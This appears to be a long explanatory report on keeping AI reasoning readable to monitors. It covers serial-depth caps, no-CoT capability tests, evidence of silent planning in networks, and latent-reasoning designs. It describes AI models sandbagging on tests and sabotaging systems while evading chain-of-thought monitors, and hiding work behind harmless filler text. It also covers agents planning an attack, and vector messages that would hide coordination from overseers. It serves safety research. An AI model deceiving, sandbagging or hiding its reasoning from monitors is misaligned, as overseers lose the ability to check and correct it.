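Sheffield and colleagues think their fourth condition already follows from the others, but they add it because it covers an especially likely way of making text unreadable. It requires backpropagation, the method that traces an error back through a network during training and adjusts the weights that contributed to it, to stop at each token. In ordinary training it already does, because the software has drawn one particular word and can't shift it slightly towards another. If backpropagation continued through the token, training could reshape whatever the model passes on at that point into something useful to the next pass but meaningless to people.

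The standard applies to the whole AI system as the developer runs it. Messages in text between agents, written summaries and written memories all end a path, so a group of agents that communicate only in text has the depth of a single forward pass. If a system runs its layers repeatedly or passes vectors from step to step, its depth is multiplied by the number of repetitions. Computers that a model uses through tool calls don't count as part of the system, so outside search programs fall under the writing rule instead.

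Redwood's version also allows more powerful gates. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ of them. A single gate can do several operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count separately, such as multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the products and applying a ReLU. Sheffield and colleagues also pack two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers into each 32-bit one and run some operations in parallel. By their count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found.

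A cap of 3,000 would therefore allow Gemma 3 1B under one version and appear to forbid it under the other. Any rule with a numerical cap needs to specify which version it uses and how hard the developer must look for a shallower circuit. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculating both the same way. A cap of "no more than twice Gemma 3 27B" would be harder to misread than a bare number.

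### A worked example with 60 layers

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

Context here means the length of text the model takes in, measured in tokens, and a cap should use the longest the model allows. Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens:

1. The width is 2¹³, so log₂ of the width is 13, and four times that is 52.
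2. The context is 2¹⁷, so log₂ of the context is 17.
3. Each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.
4. Sixty layers contribute 60 × 86 = 5,160 steps.

Doubling the context would add 60 steps to the total and doubling the width would add 240, but doubling the number of layers would add another 5,160. Even a model 1,024 times as wide, with a context 1,024 times as long, would reach only 8,160 steps. Most of the 86 steps in a layer add up long lists of products, so the model could make far fewer than 5,160 separate inferences in a row.

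The formula assumes typical proportions inside each layer and attention that covers the whole text. In Gemma 3 1B, most layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, but the formula still gives 1,976, close to the detailed count of 1,954.

Depth has grown slowly under ordinary scaling. Sheffield and colleagues find that in openly available models it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. Combining this with a fivefold yearly increase in training compute, they expect depth to grow about 22% a year. If that holds, standard transformers would take more than three years to reach a cap set at twice the depth of today's models, and about two years to reach one set at one and a half times. The fastest-growing developers would reach either cap sooner.

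### When the number is too low or too high

Redwood's measure depends on the design and the training recipe, but ordinary training after pretraining doesn't change it. This includes rewarding the model for solving hard problems, penalising it for writing at length and training it on another model's output, even if the chain of thought turns into gibberish. Suppose the 60-layer model learned to write in a code that nobody could read. It could carry out up to 5.16 million hidden successive steps over 1,000 tokens, but its measured depth would still be 5,160.

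Sheffield and colleagues deliberately defined depth so that it doesn't depend on how readable the text is. If it did, nobody could calculate it before training, and a developer who wanted a low figure would have a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which might make it less honest. Their choice is sensible for a depth cap, but a low depth doesn't show that a model's text is readable, so the writing rule needs separate tests for that.

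The figure can also be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly available model, repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers at two points in each of its 61 layers. Each round of rescaling takes 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. Rescaling so few numbers without using anything the model has learned can't involve any planning, and Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting score a flaw in their definition. Rescaling doesn't seem to explain the whole score, though. When they left it out, the longest remaining path was only 25% shorter and still had at least 9,150 steps. By comparison, the formula would give about 5,200 for a 61-layer model with the same width and context as the example above.

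Kimi-K3 is a less clear case. It replaces some ordinary attention with a mechanism that carries a running summary of the text in its activations. This adds depth that a standard transformer of the same size wouldn't have. Sheffield and colleagues find the added depth somewhat concerning, though probably less concerning than getting the same depth by stacking more layers.

A depth cap should therefore allow exceptions for calculations like DeepSeek's rescaling. A developer could justify an exception by disclosing how much arithmetic and how many learned parameters the calculation uses, without revealing the rest of the design.

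Defining depth by the shallowest possible circuit creates a subtler problem. Someone might find an ingenious circuit that computes the same function in far fewer steps than the network takes, and the network would then score low even though it reasons through a long series of unwritten steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that, when a real decision depends on the figure, experts should consider only circuits they judge natural or reasonable. For a cap, that would mean measuring the depth of the circuit closest to the one the developer runs, and accepting a shallower circuit only if its shortcuts are as ordinary as adding numbers in pairs.

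## Testing how far models can plan without writing anything down

A depth calculation can't show how much a trained model plans, so evaluators stop the model from writing any reasoning and test which tasks it can still do. Researchers call what it can do without written reasoning its no-CoT capability.

### Measuring in minutes of human work

The usual test has three steps:

1. Evaluators collect tasks with answers that are easy to check, and estimate how long a skilled person would need for each one.
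2. They switch off the model's reasoning, tell it to answer at once and check that it has written no working.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time, and read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

That time is the model's no-CoT time horizon. The curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is three minutes and k is 0.55, the model would solve about 65% of one-minute tasks, half of three-minute tasks and 22% of half-hour tasks. A model with a three-minute horizon can therefore still solve some much longer tasks. Anyone trying to rule out a dangerous ability should worry about the 22%, because a widely used model gets many attempts.

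In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, which used about 900 fairly easy competition problems. He had no timings from real contestants, so he used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, to estimate them with its reasoning switched on. When Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately, its time horizon was 3.5 minutes. Greenblatt found that the time horizon of Anthropic's leading models had doubled about every nine months.

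Ward and colleagues, who found a doubling roughly every year, tested a wider range of tasks, including school exams, code, puzzles and spotting sabotage. A follow-up on the same tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives their figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as 3.0 minutes. Its 95% interval is 50 seconds to just over an hour, so the agreement with Greenblatt's figure may be partly luck.

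The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also uses competition maths. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports UK AISI's results for two models.

| Tester | Tasks | Model | No-CoT time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Competition maths | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 minutes |
| Ward and colleagues | About 30 mixed benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | 3.0 minutes |
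| UK AISI | Competition maths | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.6 minutes |
| UK AISI | Competition maths | GPT-6 Astra | 30.9 minutes |

The horizon grew more than eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. At one doubling a year, that growth would take about three years. Ward and colleagues had expected horizons to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

### How far to trust the minutes

UK AISI warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. Competition problems circulate online with their solutions, and a model that saw them in training could recall an answer instead of working it out. But contamination can't easily explain the whole jump, because Astra also improved on tasks where old competition answers wouldn't help. On a task of following a chain of lookups, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%. On one about cause and effect, the scores were 44% and 100%. New, unpublished problems would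 be a better check.

Even without contamination, the minutes people take on a task partly measure how slow people are rather than how much planning the task requires. Someone may need several minutes to multiply two five-digit numbers, though this involves hardly any planning. A contestant may spend most of half an hour looking for a trick that a model recognises immediately.

The method also becomes unreliable when a model does too well. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks in Ward and colleagues' suite, which left the fitted curve almost flat. The curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours, but extending it gives the implausible prediction that Astra, without writing any reasoning, would solve about 32% of tasks that take a person forty hours.

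To get a more sensible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all ten. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes. One reader fairly objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every two-hour task. The median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on how many imaginary benchmarks the researchers added and how long the tasks were. If a writing rule allowed "no more than 20 minutes" of no-CoT capability, the developer and the inspector would argue about how to fit the curve.

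### Scores on planning puzzles

Anyone writing a rule about hidden planning needs to know how well models plan, and an average score over maths, code and exam questions doesn't measure this well. Some tasks in the suite test planning more directly. One is the Tower of London puzzle, which psychologists use to test planning in people. The player moves coloured balls between pegs to reach a target pattern in as few moves as possible. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 scored 37% on this puzzle and Astra scored 70%. On chess puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 34% and Astra scored 78%.

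Those are large gains, but the horizons are short. Astra's was about 20 seconds on the Tower of London and about a minute on chess puzzles, though it was around two hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. Astra seems to be much better at judging material in front of it than at working through a sequence of moves, so a horizon of half an hour doesn't mean that it can silently make a plan that would take a person half an hour.

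Even the puzzle scores need careful interpretation. The model answers each puzzle with a single token, so a correct answer might come from recognising the pattern rather than planning, and a wrong one might come from misreading the board.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that developers instead measure how much a new design improves no-CoT capability and overall capability, and compare both gains with the historical trend. If no-CoT capability rises unusually fast, the design has probably made it easier to reason without writing. This method avoids most of the trouble with human timings. Redwood also wants the tests to focus on the most worrying abilities, such as subverting oversight. Such tests would be more useful for a rule requiring written reasoning than another maths score.

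### Chaining facts together

To predict where a plan leads, a model has to use one conclusion to reach the next. Multi-hop questions test whether it can do this in its activations. In one of Greenblatt's questions, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. It has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, without writing down the 86.

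Greenblatt published these tests on the Redwood Research blog. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. At four hops, every model he tested did little or no better than chance.

A model can sometimes use a shortcut to answer a question that seems to require combining two facts. Suppose a question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If her name often appeared near "United States" in the training data, a model could guess correctly without working out that the year was 1984. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. When the best models could recall both facts, they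 combined them about 80% of the time if the link was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts that they couldn't have seen anywhere else. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had learned from ordinary text.

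The order of the layers may explain this. A model has to find the first fact before it can look up the second, so the second must be available in a later layer. A fact that appears in thousands of documents may be available in more layers than one learned in a short round of extra training. If that is right, silent planning would be hardest with facts a model has only just learned in training.

On the chained lookup task, however, Astra made no mistakes even with ten lookups in a row. Ten steps are enough for a short plan, but looking up an entry is much easier than predicting how a suspicious colleague will react, so this result doesn't show that Astra could plan ten moves ahead.

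### Thinking over filler

A model may also benefit from text that contains no reasoning. Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 500, that the tester adds to the end of a question. The network computes another column of activations for each one. Like any extra text, filler adds very little opaque serial depth, but it allows more parallel computation.

Schulz warns that tests without filler can underestimate a model for this reason. The follow-up on Astra, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, shows how large the effect can be on competition maths:

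| Filler tokens | Gain over 77.1% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 9.5 points |
| 500 | 12.4 points |
| 1,000 | 11.6 points |

Astra made fewer than half as many mistakes with 500 filler tokens as with none. The gains were smaller on a set of hard science questions, at most 3.7 points. On a benchmark about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered the score by about 14 points. Evaluators should therefore try several filler lengths and keep the best result for each task.

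A model could use a harmless chain of thought as filler. It could write 500 tokens about code formatting while using the extra activations to work on something else, and a monitor would see only the formatting. If the developer has already tested the model with filler and found that it can't do anything dangerous, this trick gives it no ability beyond what was tested.

### Looking for plans in the activations

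Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out whether it looked ahead to reach its answer. They often start with a probe, a small program trained to read one piece of information from the activations, such as the move a chess network will make two turns later. But the network might carry that information without using it, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model were using a plan.

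Jenner and colleagues did both in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with its separate search switched off so the network had to choose its move in one pass. The network processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token, so the researchers could change the activations for one square at a time. They copied activations from a slightly altered position, where the best move was different, into the original.

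Copying activations from an altered position into the square where the chess network Leela's following move would land disrupted its choice of the current move unusually strongly. A probe could also read that later move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Counting the opponent's reply, Leela was looking three moves ahead. The result applies to puzzles with one clearly best line, chosen because a weaker network got them wrong. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that Leela processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. Considering several lines is closer to searching among plans than following a single line is.

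Sokoban gives stronger evidence of a complete plan. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without being programmed to plan.

Bush and colleagues used probes to read, for each square of the board, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way it would push a box off it. Together, the readings showed whole routes for the boxes, many moves long, that the agent had not yet carried out. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the agent usually followed it, even when it was longer. They also found that the network extended its plans from both ends and changed them when a route turned out to be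 blocked. Unlike an ordinary transformer, this network carries activations over from one move to the next, so it can keep working on a plan without writing anything.

The best-known evidence from a language model concerns rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, a line of verse ending in "grab it". The model wrote a seven-word second line ending in "rabbit". Before it wrote the first word of that line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings.

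When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. Injecting a word worked in about 70% of attempts across 25 poems. The model had two candidate words and wrote towards one of them. This is a very small plan, but a monitor reading the text at that point could not have detected it.

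These studies show that networks can look ahead without writing anything down. The longest plans came from a specialized recurrent network that plays a game, while the language model's plan covered only a single line of verse. None of the studies shows a language model silently comparing courses of action in the world and predicting how people would respond.

### When researchers find nothing

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani and colleagues looked for the same kind of planned rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller Google model. They concluded that it improvises, finding its rhyme only at the end of the line. That is believable for this model and this task, but a similar result would not show that a model never plans silently.

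A probe finds only what its designers trained it to find. Bush and colleagues had to guess that the Sokoban network stored its plan square by square. If it had stored the plan in another form, their probes might have failed even though the network played just as well. Language models are harder to probe because nobody knows how they would represent a plan to deceive a reviewer. Anthropic says its own method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

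Interventions can also miss a plan. A network may hold the same information in several places, so damaging one changes nothing. It may also plan only when a problem is hard enough. If Jenner and colleagues had used easy chess positions, where a familiar move works, averaging the results could have hidden the effect.

Silent planning that happens rarely is especially easy to miss. If a model plans silently in one situation out of 1,000, and researchers examine 300 situations at random, they have a 74% chance of seeing no cases. Finding no silent planning is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the writing rule, although finding some can show that the model breaks it.

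### A harmful plan can be short

The first premise of the argument for the writing rule is that dangerous plans need long reasoning. This is plausible for a long operation against alert opponents, but many harmful acts don't require such an operation.

Deliberately failing a test, known as sandbagging, may be the simplest plan for a model to carry out without writing anything down, because it only has to know the right answer and pick another. OpenAI told its models to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes, but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

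Other plans are longer, but the model doesn't have to invent them. In a separate simulated test, OpenAI asked models to sabotage the company's systems while doing an ordinary coding job. Some runs included step-by-step instructions, and others gave only the goal. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading a monitor that read only the chain of thought, particularly when it had the instructions. A model that remembers a method from its training is in much the same position as one given the steps.

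A model can also put a plan together as it goes. After a model has done thousands of hacking exercises, finding a password, logging in and copying a file may each be routine, and the result of one step suggests the next. The model never needs to hold the whole plan in its activations. OpenAI saw something like this when it told Astra to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor would read only its chain of thought. Some of the successful attacks were a series of commands with no chain of thought.

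Readers of the follow-up on Astra disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that even four minutes' worth of silent thinking is enough for a model to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help it find a way out, and that it could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes' worth isn't enough for a model to evade good monitors or escape, as long as AI companies are moderately competent.

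They may both be right, since starting to look for an escape route takes far less planning than completing an escape. Repeating a short burst of planning doesn't automatically produce a long plan. Each burst has to continue from where the last one stopped, and a model that writes no reasoning can pass on only what its actions and their results reveal, plus whatever later passes can still draw from its earlier activations.

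Some evidence suggests that models still have to write out difficult reasoning. OpenAI gave its models hard maths problems to solve secretly during a programming job, and told them to hide the answer in the code. It chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol could solve them without a monitor noticing. The test supports the second premise, that long reasoning must pass through text. It isn't evidence for or against the first, because OpenAI chose the problems for their difficulty rather than the harm they could do.

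The first premise should therefore be narrowed to the claim that dangerous plans need written reasoning when they are long and new to the model. For short or familiar plans, monitoring the model's actions sometimes works. In the decoy test, a monitor that could see the commands as well as the reasoning caught every attack. Monitoring actions works badly for sandbagging, where the only action is a wrong answer. OpenAI's general-purpose monitor caught almost none of the deliberate mistakes on the multiple-choice questions, even when it could see the full record.

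A developer could find out where the writing rule gives protection by listing the harms it fears and testing whether the model can cause each one with its chain of thought switched off. The model should get filler tokens and, in some runs, step-by-step instructions. If it succeeds, the rule gives no protection against that harm.

A model that fails a no-CoT test may be sandbagging, and such a test is easy to fail on purpose. Redwood recommends substantial fine-tuning, or further training, on similar tasks before measuring what the model can do. This makes it harder for a model to hide an ability it already has, but the developer has to train a separate copy so that the model it is about to release doesn't learn to plan without writing.

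## Assessing architectures that reason in vectors instead of words

A transformer that reasons in text discards most of what it has computed each time it writes a token. The 60-layer model from the depth calculation represents each token with 8,192 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, the last layer's output holds 131,072 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the appeal of sending the numbers back to the first layer instead of words.

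Latent reasoning, informally called "neuralese", is multi-step reasoning that passes from one step to the next as vectors (lists of numbers) without becoming words. Some designs only lengthen the computation between words, while others eliminate the words.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs each token's activations through some of its layers several times before producing the next token. This adds successive steps without adding parameters. Looping all 60 layers four times would raise the example model's depth from 5,160 to 20,640. Sheffield and colleagues report that no openly available chain-of-thought model has a depth above 17,000, so four loops would take this model past all of them. Three loops would raise its depth to 15,480, which is still below 17,000.

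Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released a looped model called Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. The first six and last six of its 24 layers run once and the middle twelve run three times, so each token goes through the equivalent of 48 layers. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a Russian news report on the release, gives the company's results for a separate research version with an adjustable number of loops. Going from one loop to three raised the no-CoT time horizon from 16 seconds to 37. At the yearly doubling Ward and colleagues found, ordinary progress would take about 14 months to produce the same gain. On a test of successive logical operations, the research version kept improving up to ten loops, although it had trained with at most five.

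The company says that the chains of thought got shorter but stayed readable, and that tests for hidden harmful behaviour showed no clear deterioration. These findings have not been independently confirmed. One would expect the chains of thought to get shorter if the model had moved some of its reasoning out of the text.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that depth matters much more than looping itself. A 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and might be slightly easier, because repeated layers can do fewer different things. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of how language models work, also calls looping a tiny tweak that doesn't necessarily hide reasoning. They seem to be right about two loops. A ban on looping would forbid Inkling, which has 48 effective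 layers, but allow an ordinary model with 120.

But loops are much easier to add than layers. A developer has to train a bigger network to double the number of layers, but can double the number of loops just by changing a setting in some cases. Geiping and colleagues' 2025 looped model very rarely ran 64 loops in training, yet it could use 64 effectively afterwards. With 64 loops, the 60-layer model would have a depth of 330,240. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* concedes that nobody knows whether that many loops would be practical in a large model. A depth cap should still apply to the largest number of loops at which a model works well, even if the developer normally runs fewer.

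Looping a finished model that wasn't trained for it seems to achieve little. An earlier study reported a gain of 2.6 percentage points on a broad knowledge test for a model with 4 billion parameters, and at most 1.1 points for one with 30 billion. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes a small firm's attempt to repeat this on models with 27 billion and 125 billion parameters. The firm tried dozens of settings, and none raised accuracy by more than chance would explain. This is mildly reassuring about people who download an open model and try to deepen it by looping, though a multiple-choice knowledge test is a poor measure of planning.

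An inspector who only counts loops could miss a much larger increase in depth. Attention stores information about earlier tokens in a cache. Normally a layer can read only what the same layer stored on the same loop, so the first loop can't use results from the last. Geiping and colleagues also proposed letting the loops share one cache to save memory. The first loop on a new token could then use the last loop's results from the previous token, and Sheffield and colleagues point out that depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. In the 60-layer model with four loops, each new token could add three more trips through the layers, so 1,000 tokens could bring the depth above 15 million.

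### Sending a vector along with each word

A full-bandwidth transformer still writes ordinary text, but it also passes a vector from each token to the next. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe how it generates text:

1. The network finishes a pass, and the software draws a token from the probabilities as usual.
2. The software keeps the last layer's vector, which an ordinary model would throw away.
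3. A small extra component combines that vector with the new token.
4. The combination enters the first layer as the input for the next pass.

The extra component adds less than 1% to the computation in each pass. A result from the model's last layer can now return to the first layer without being turned into a word, and the network can continue processing it there.

Wang and colleagues say that this adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text, because an ordinary model also needs 1,000 successive passes to write 1,000 tokens. That is true of the total depth, but monitoring depends on the depth between readable points. A full-bandwidth model can carry a chain of reasoning in its vectors through all 1,000 passes while writing unrelated words. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count the whole chain, which gives the 60-layer model a depth of 5.16 million.

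The published gains are modest. This table gives percentage scores for models with a billion parameters after Wang and colleagues had trained them to follow instructions:

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion training tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion | Ordinary, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 68.4 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 46.4 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
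| MBPP (coding) | 40.3 | 40.6 | 41.9 |

The full-bandwidth model beat the ordinary model trained on the same amount of text in three of four tests, and in all four when it read the prompt twice before answering.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) widen the channel further in *Attention Latent Feedback*. They found that the last layer isn't the best one to feed back, probably because it specialises in predicting the next word, which the next pass receives anyway. In their design, the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer can each read what that part and all deeper parts produced for the previous token. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score over 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. The depth would again run into the millions over 1,000 tokens, because a result from the top of one pass can reach the bottom of the next.

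### How much of the depth do these models use?

An experiment in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* suggests that these models use very little of the depth available to them. To resume an old conversation, the software has to rebuild the model's cached activations from the saved text. In principle this takes one pass per token, because each vector depends on the one before. Wang and colleagues instead ran the whole text through the network a few times, giving each token the preceding token's vector from the previous run. After three runs, the rebuilt cache differed from the original by about 1.2%, and the model's top choice for the next token was the same 99.88% of the time.

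Three runs through the 60-layer model have a depth of only 15,480. If a calculation this shallow gives almost the same predictions, the model can't have depended much on long chains of unwritten reasoning. An inspector could test for such reasoning by replaying a model's records with three or four runs and looking for places where the predictions differ from the original ones.

The result comes from four maths solutions averaging 420 tokens. The models had also trained with at most three runs, which gave them little practice at building longer chains. A model rewarded for solving hard problems might learn to use far more of the available depth. Evaluators using the replay test would also have to examine rare disagreements closely, because a single changed word can turn a safe command into a harmful one.

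### Replacing the words

Ramji and colleagues (2026) have the model still reason in tokens, but these are new symbols added to its vocabulary, and training doesn't tie them to human language. A monitor can see a record of the reasoning but has no list of what the symbols mean.

Superposed tokens are blends of ordinary words. Suppose the delivery van's planner gives "bakery" a 60% chance of being the next stop and "school" 40%. An ordinary model would sample one of the two words. The method of Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead mixes their vectors in those proportions and feeds the mixture back in. The monitor could print the percentages in readable form, but pretraining didn't include such mixtures, so nobody can be sure that the model processes this one as "bakery or school". If it does, it may be carrying two candidate plans forward at once.

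Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no tokens at all while it reasons:

1. The model reads the question as ordinary text.
2. At the end of the pass, the software takes the last layer's vector and doesn't draw a token.
3. That vector goes into the first layer in the place where the next token would have gone.
4. The software repeats this for as many steps as the developer allows.
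5. The model switches back to text and writes its answer.

Backpropagation runs through the vectors during training, which Redwood's standard for a readable point rules out. Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The method took about a tenth to a third as many steps as written reasoning, but was sometimes less accurate.

Sheffield and colleagues treat all three methods alike and multiply the depth of one pass by the number of unreadable steps:

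| Version of the 60-layer model | Depth | Multiple of 17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,160 | 0.3 |
| Looped 4 times | 20,640 | 1.2 |
| 10 latent steps | 51,600 | 3 |
| Looped 64 times | 330,240 | 19 |
| 1,000 latent steps | 5,160,000 | 304 |

Invented symbols carry far less information per step than Coconut's vectors, even though the depth is the same. Sheffield and colleagues consider an alternative definition that would count any sufficiently narrow channel as readable, including invented symbols. They note that Coconut's way of reasoning may become useful at a much smaller scale of training, so a rule that covered only vectors might still cover what developers build first. But the alternative definition is too lenient for a writing rule, because a thousand symbols from a vocabulary of 262,144 can hold 18,000 bits, which is as much as a thousand ordinary tokens and plenty for a plan.

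### Memories and messages in vectors

An assistant that reasons in plain text can still carry hidden work from one day to the next. Some AI systems already save written notes for later conversations. If a system saved vectors instead, each session could read them, develop them further and store the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that layers, width and length of text then don't limit depth. Depth depends instead on how often the system updates the memory. If the 60-layer model rewrote one vector in one pass each day, the chain would reach a depth of about 1.9 million after a year.

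Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat less worrying than Coconut because its loop runs so slowly. They mention a possible exemption for loops that run only once a day or once a week. This exemption might suit a memory of someone's taste in music, but it would be a mistake for general assistants, because a loop that slow could still support a plan that takes months to carry out.

Some systems adjust their own weights while they work on a task, which stores information in a form that is just as hard to read as vectors. Sheffield and colleagues worry most about versions in which earlier training has taught the network what to store, because that training rewards the network for storing information it can use later.

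Agents could also send one another vectors. Investigators could reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face because the agents had planned it in text. If the agents had used vectors, the investigators would have had only lists of numbers to work from.

Depth doesn't fully capture this danger. Suppose 100 agents each reason through 1,000 latent steps and then report to one another in text. If they switch to reporting in vectors, the longest chain might grow only slightly, but 100 separate hidden calculations become one. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose also tracking the largest amount of computation that any group of models performs without readable text in between. They expect that building a capable latent reasoner would take a lot of research, but that connecting many copies might then be very easy. A rule should therefore forbid vector messages between models, even if it permits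 some latent reasoning inside each one.

### Recurrent layers and text diffusion

Recurrent layers, such as those in Kimi-K3, update their running summary of the text at every token, which appears to create a long chain of unreadable computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the depth of a general recurrent network grows in proportion to the number of layers plus the number of tokens. For 60 layers and 131,072 tokens, the depth is about 1.7 million before constant factors.

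Kimi-K3's layers are much shallower than that. Their updates are simple enough to combine, as a circuit can add eight numbers in pairs. The software usually runs the updates one after another, but a far shallower calculation gives the same result. Sheffield and colleagues therefore describe the increase in depth as moderate.

A ban on recurrence would also affect many existing models. In one of the two popular open models that Digisensus tested, 48 of the 64 layers are of a related type. The drafter should ask whether the updates can be combined in this way. If they can, the depth cap can apply to the layer as it does to any other.

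Text diffusion models start with a block of blanks or noise and revise the whole block over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. In some of these models, only words pass from one draft to the next, so both methods of calculating depth treat every draft as readable. A 60-layer model that made 50 drafts would still have a depth of 5,160.

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also passes vectors between drafts. Sheffield and colleagues count these vectors as unreadable, so a 60-layer model that writes 50 drafts would have a depth of 258,000.

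Even drafts made only of words may be hard to follow. A text diffusion model can change the third step of an argument and its conclusion at once, so the order of the text no longer shows the order of the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that such models may lose the explanatory value of a chain of thought even when their depth is low. A monitor also has more to read, since 50 drafts of 1,000 tokens come to 50,000 tokens. Because low depth isn't enough to show that a monitor can follow the drafts, a developer who wants to use text diffusion under a writing rule should have to show this separately.

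### Why developers might switch, and what holds them back

These designs are attractive because they make better use of each token. Xiong and colleagues report that theirs adds only about 1.1% to the computation per generated token. With 1.6 billion parameters, their model performed as well as an ordinary one trained on 1.38 times as much text. The improvement in predicting text was about the same at all three model sizes they tried, up to 4 billion parameters, which is a reason to take the approach seriously. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues trained anything larger.

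Training is the main obstacle. An ordinary transformer trains quickly because the text already exists, so it can process every token of a passage at once. In a full-bandwidth model, token 500 depends on the vector from token 499, which depends on the vector from token 498. To avoid processing tokens one at a time, Wang and colleagues passed the whole passage through the network two or three times, only in the last quarter of training. With at most two passes, the model became unstable when the vectors had to go through more steps than it had trained on. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed the problem.

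The extra runs offset much of the gain. Wang and colleagues say that their models match or approach ordinary ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text, but training them takes between 1.28 and 1.5 times as much computation. The schedule that uses the least computation would save about 15% overall, and the one that uses the most would save nothing. Xiong and colleagues' design needs two runs for a quarter of training, which raises computation to about 1.25 times the ordinary amount for a benefit worth 1.38 times, a saving of about a tenth. These designs would appeal more to a developer running out of training text.

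Shorter reasoning could be worth more, since developers pay for every token their models generate. Before instruction training, the full-bandwidth models often solved problems with less written reasoning, but the effect was weaker afterwards. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned to write out every step again from training examples that ordinary models had written.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at hard problems, might bring the shorter reasoning back, but it is awkward to use with these designs because the developer often has to calculate how likely the current model is to write an attempt that an earlier version wrote. An ordinary model can do this for a 10,000-token attempt in one pass, while a full-bandwidth model would need 10,000 passes in a row. Wang and colleagues suggest reusing the earlier version's vectors or approximating them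 with a few passes over the text, but say they haven't tested either idea in training.

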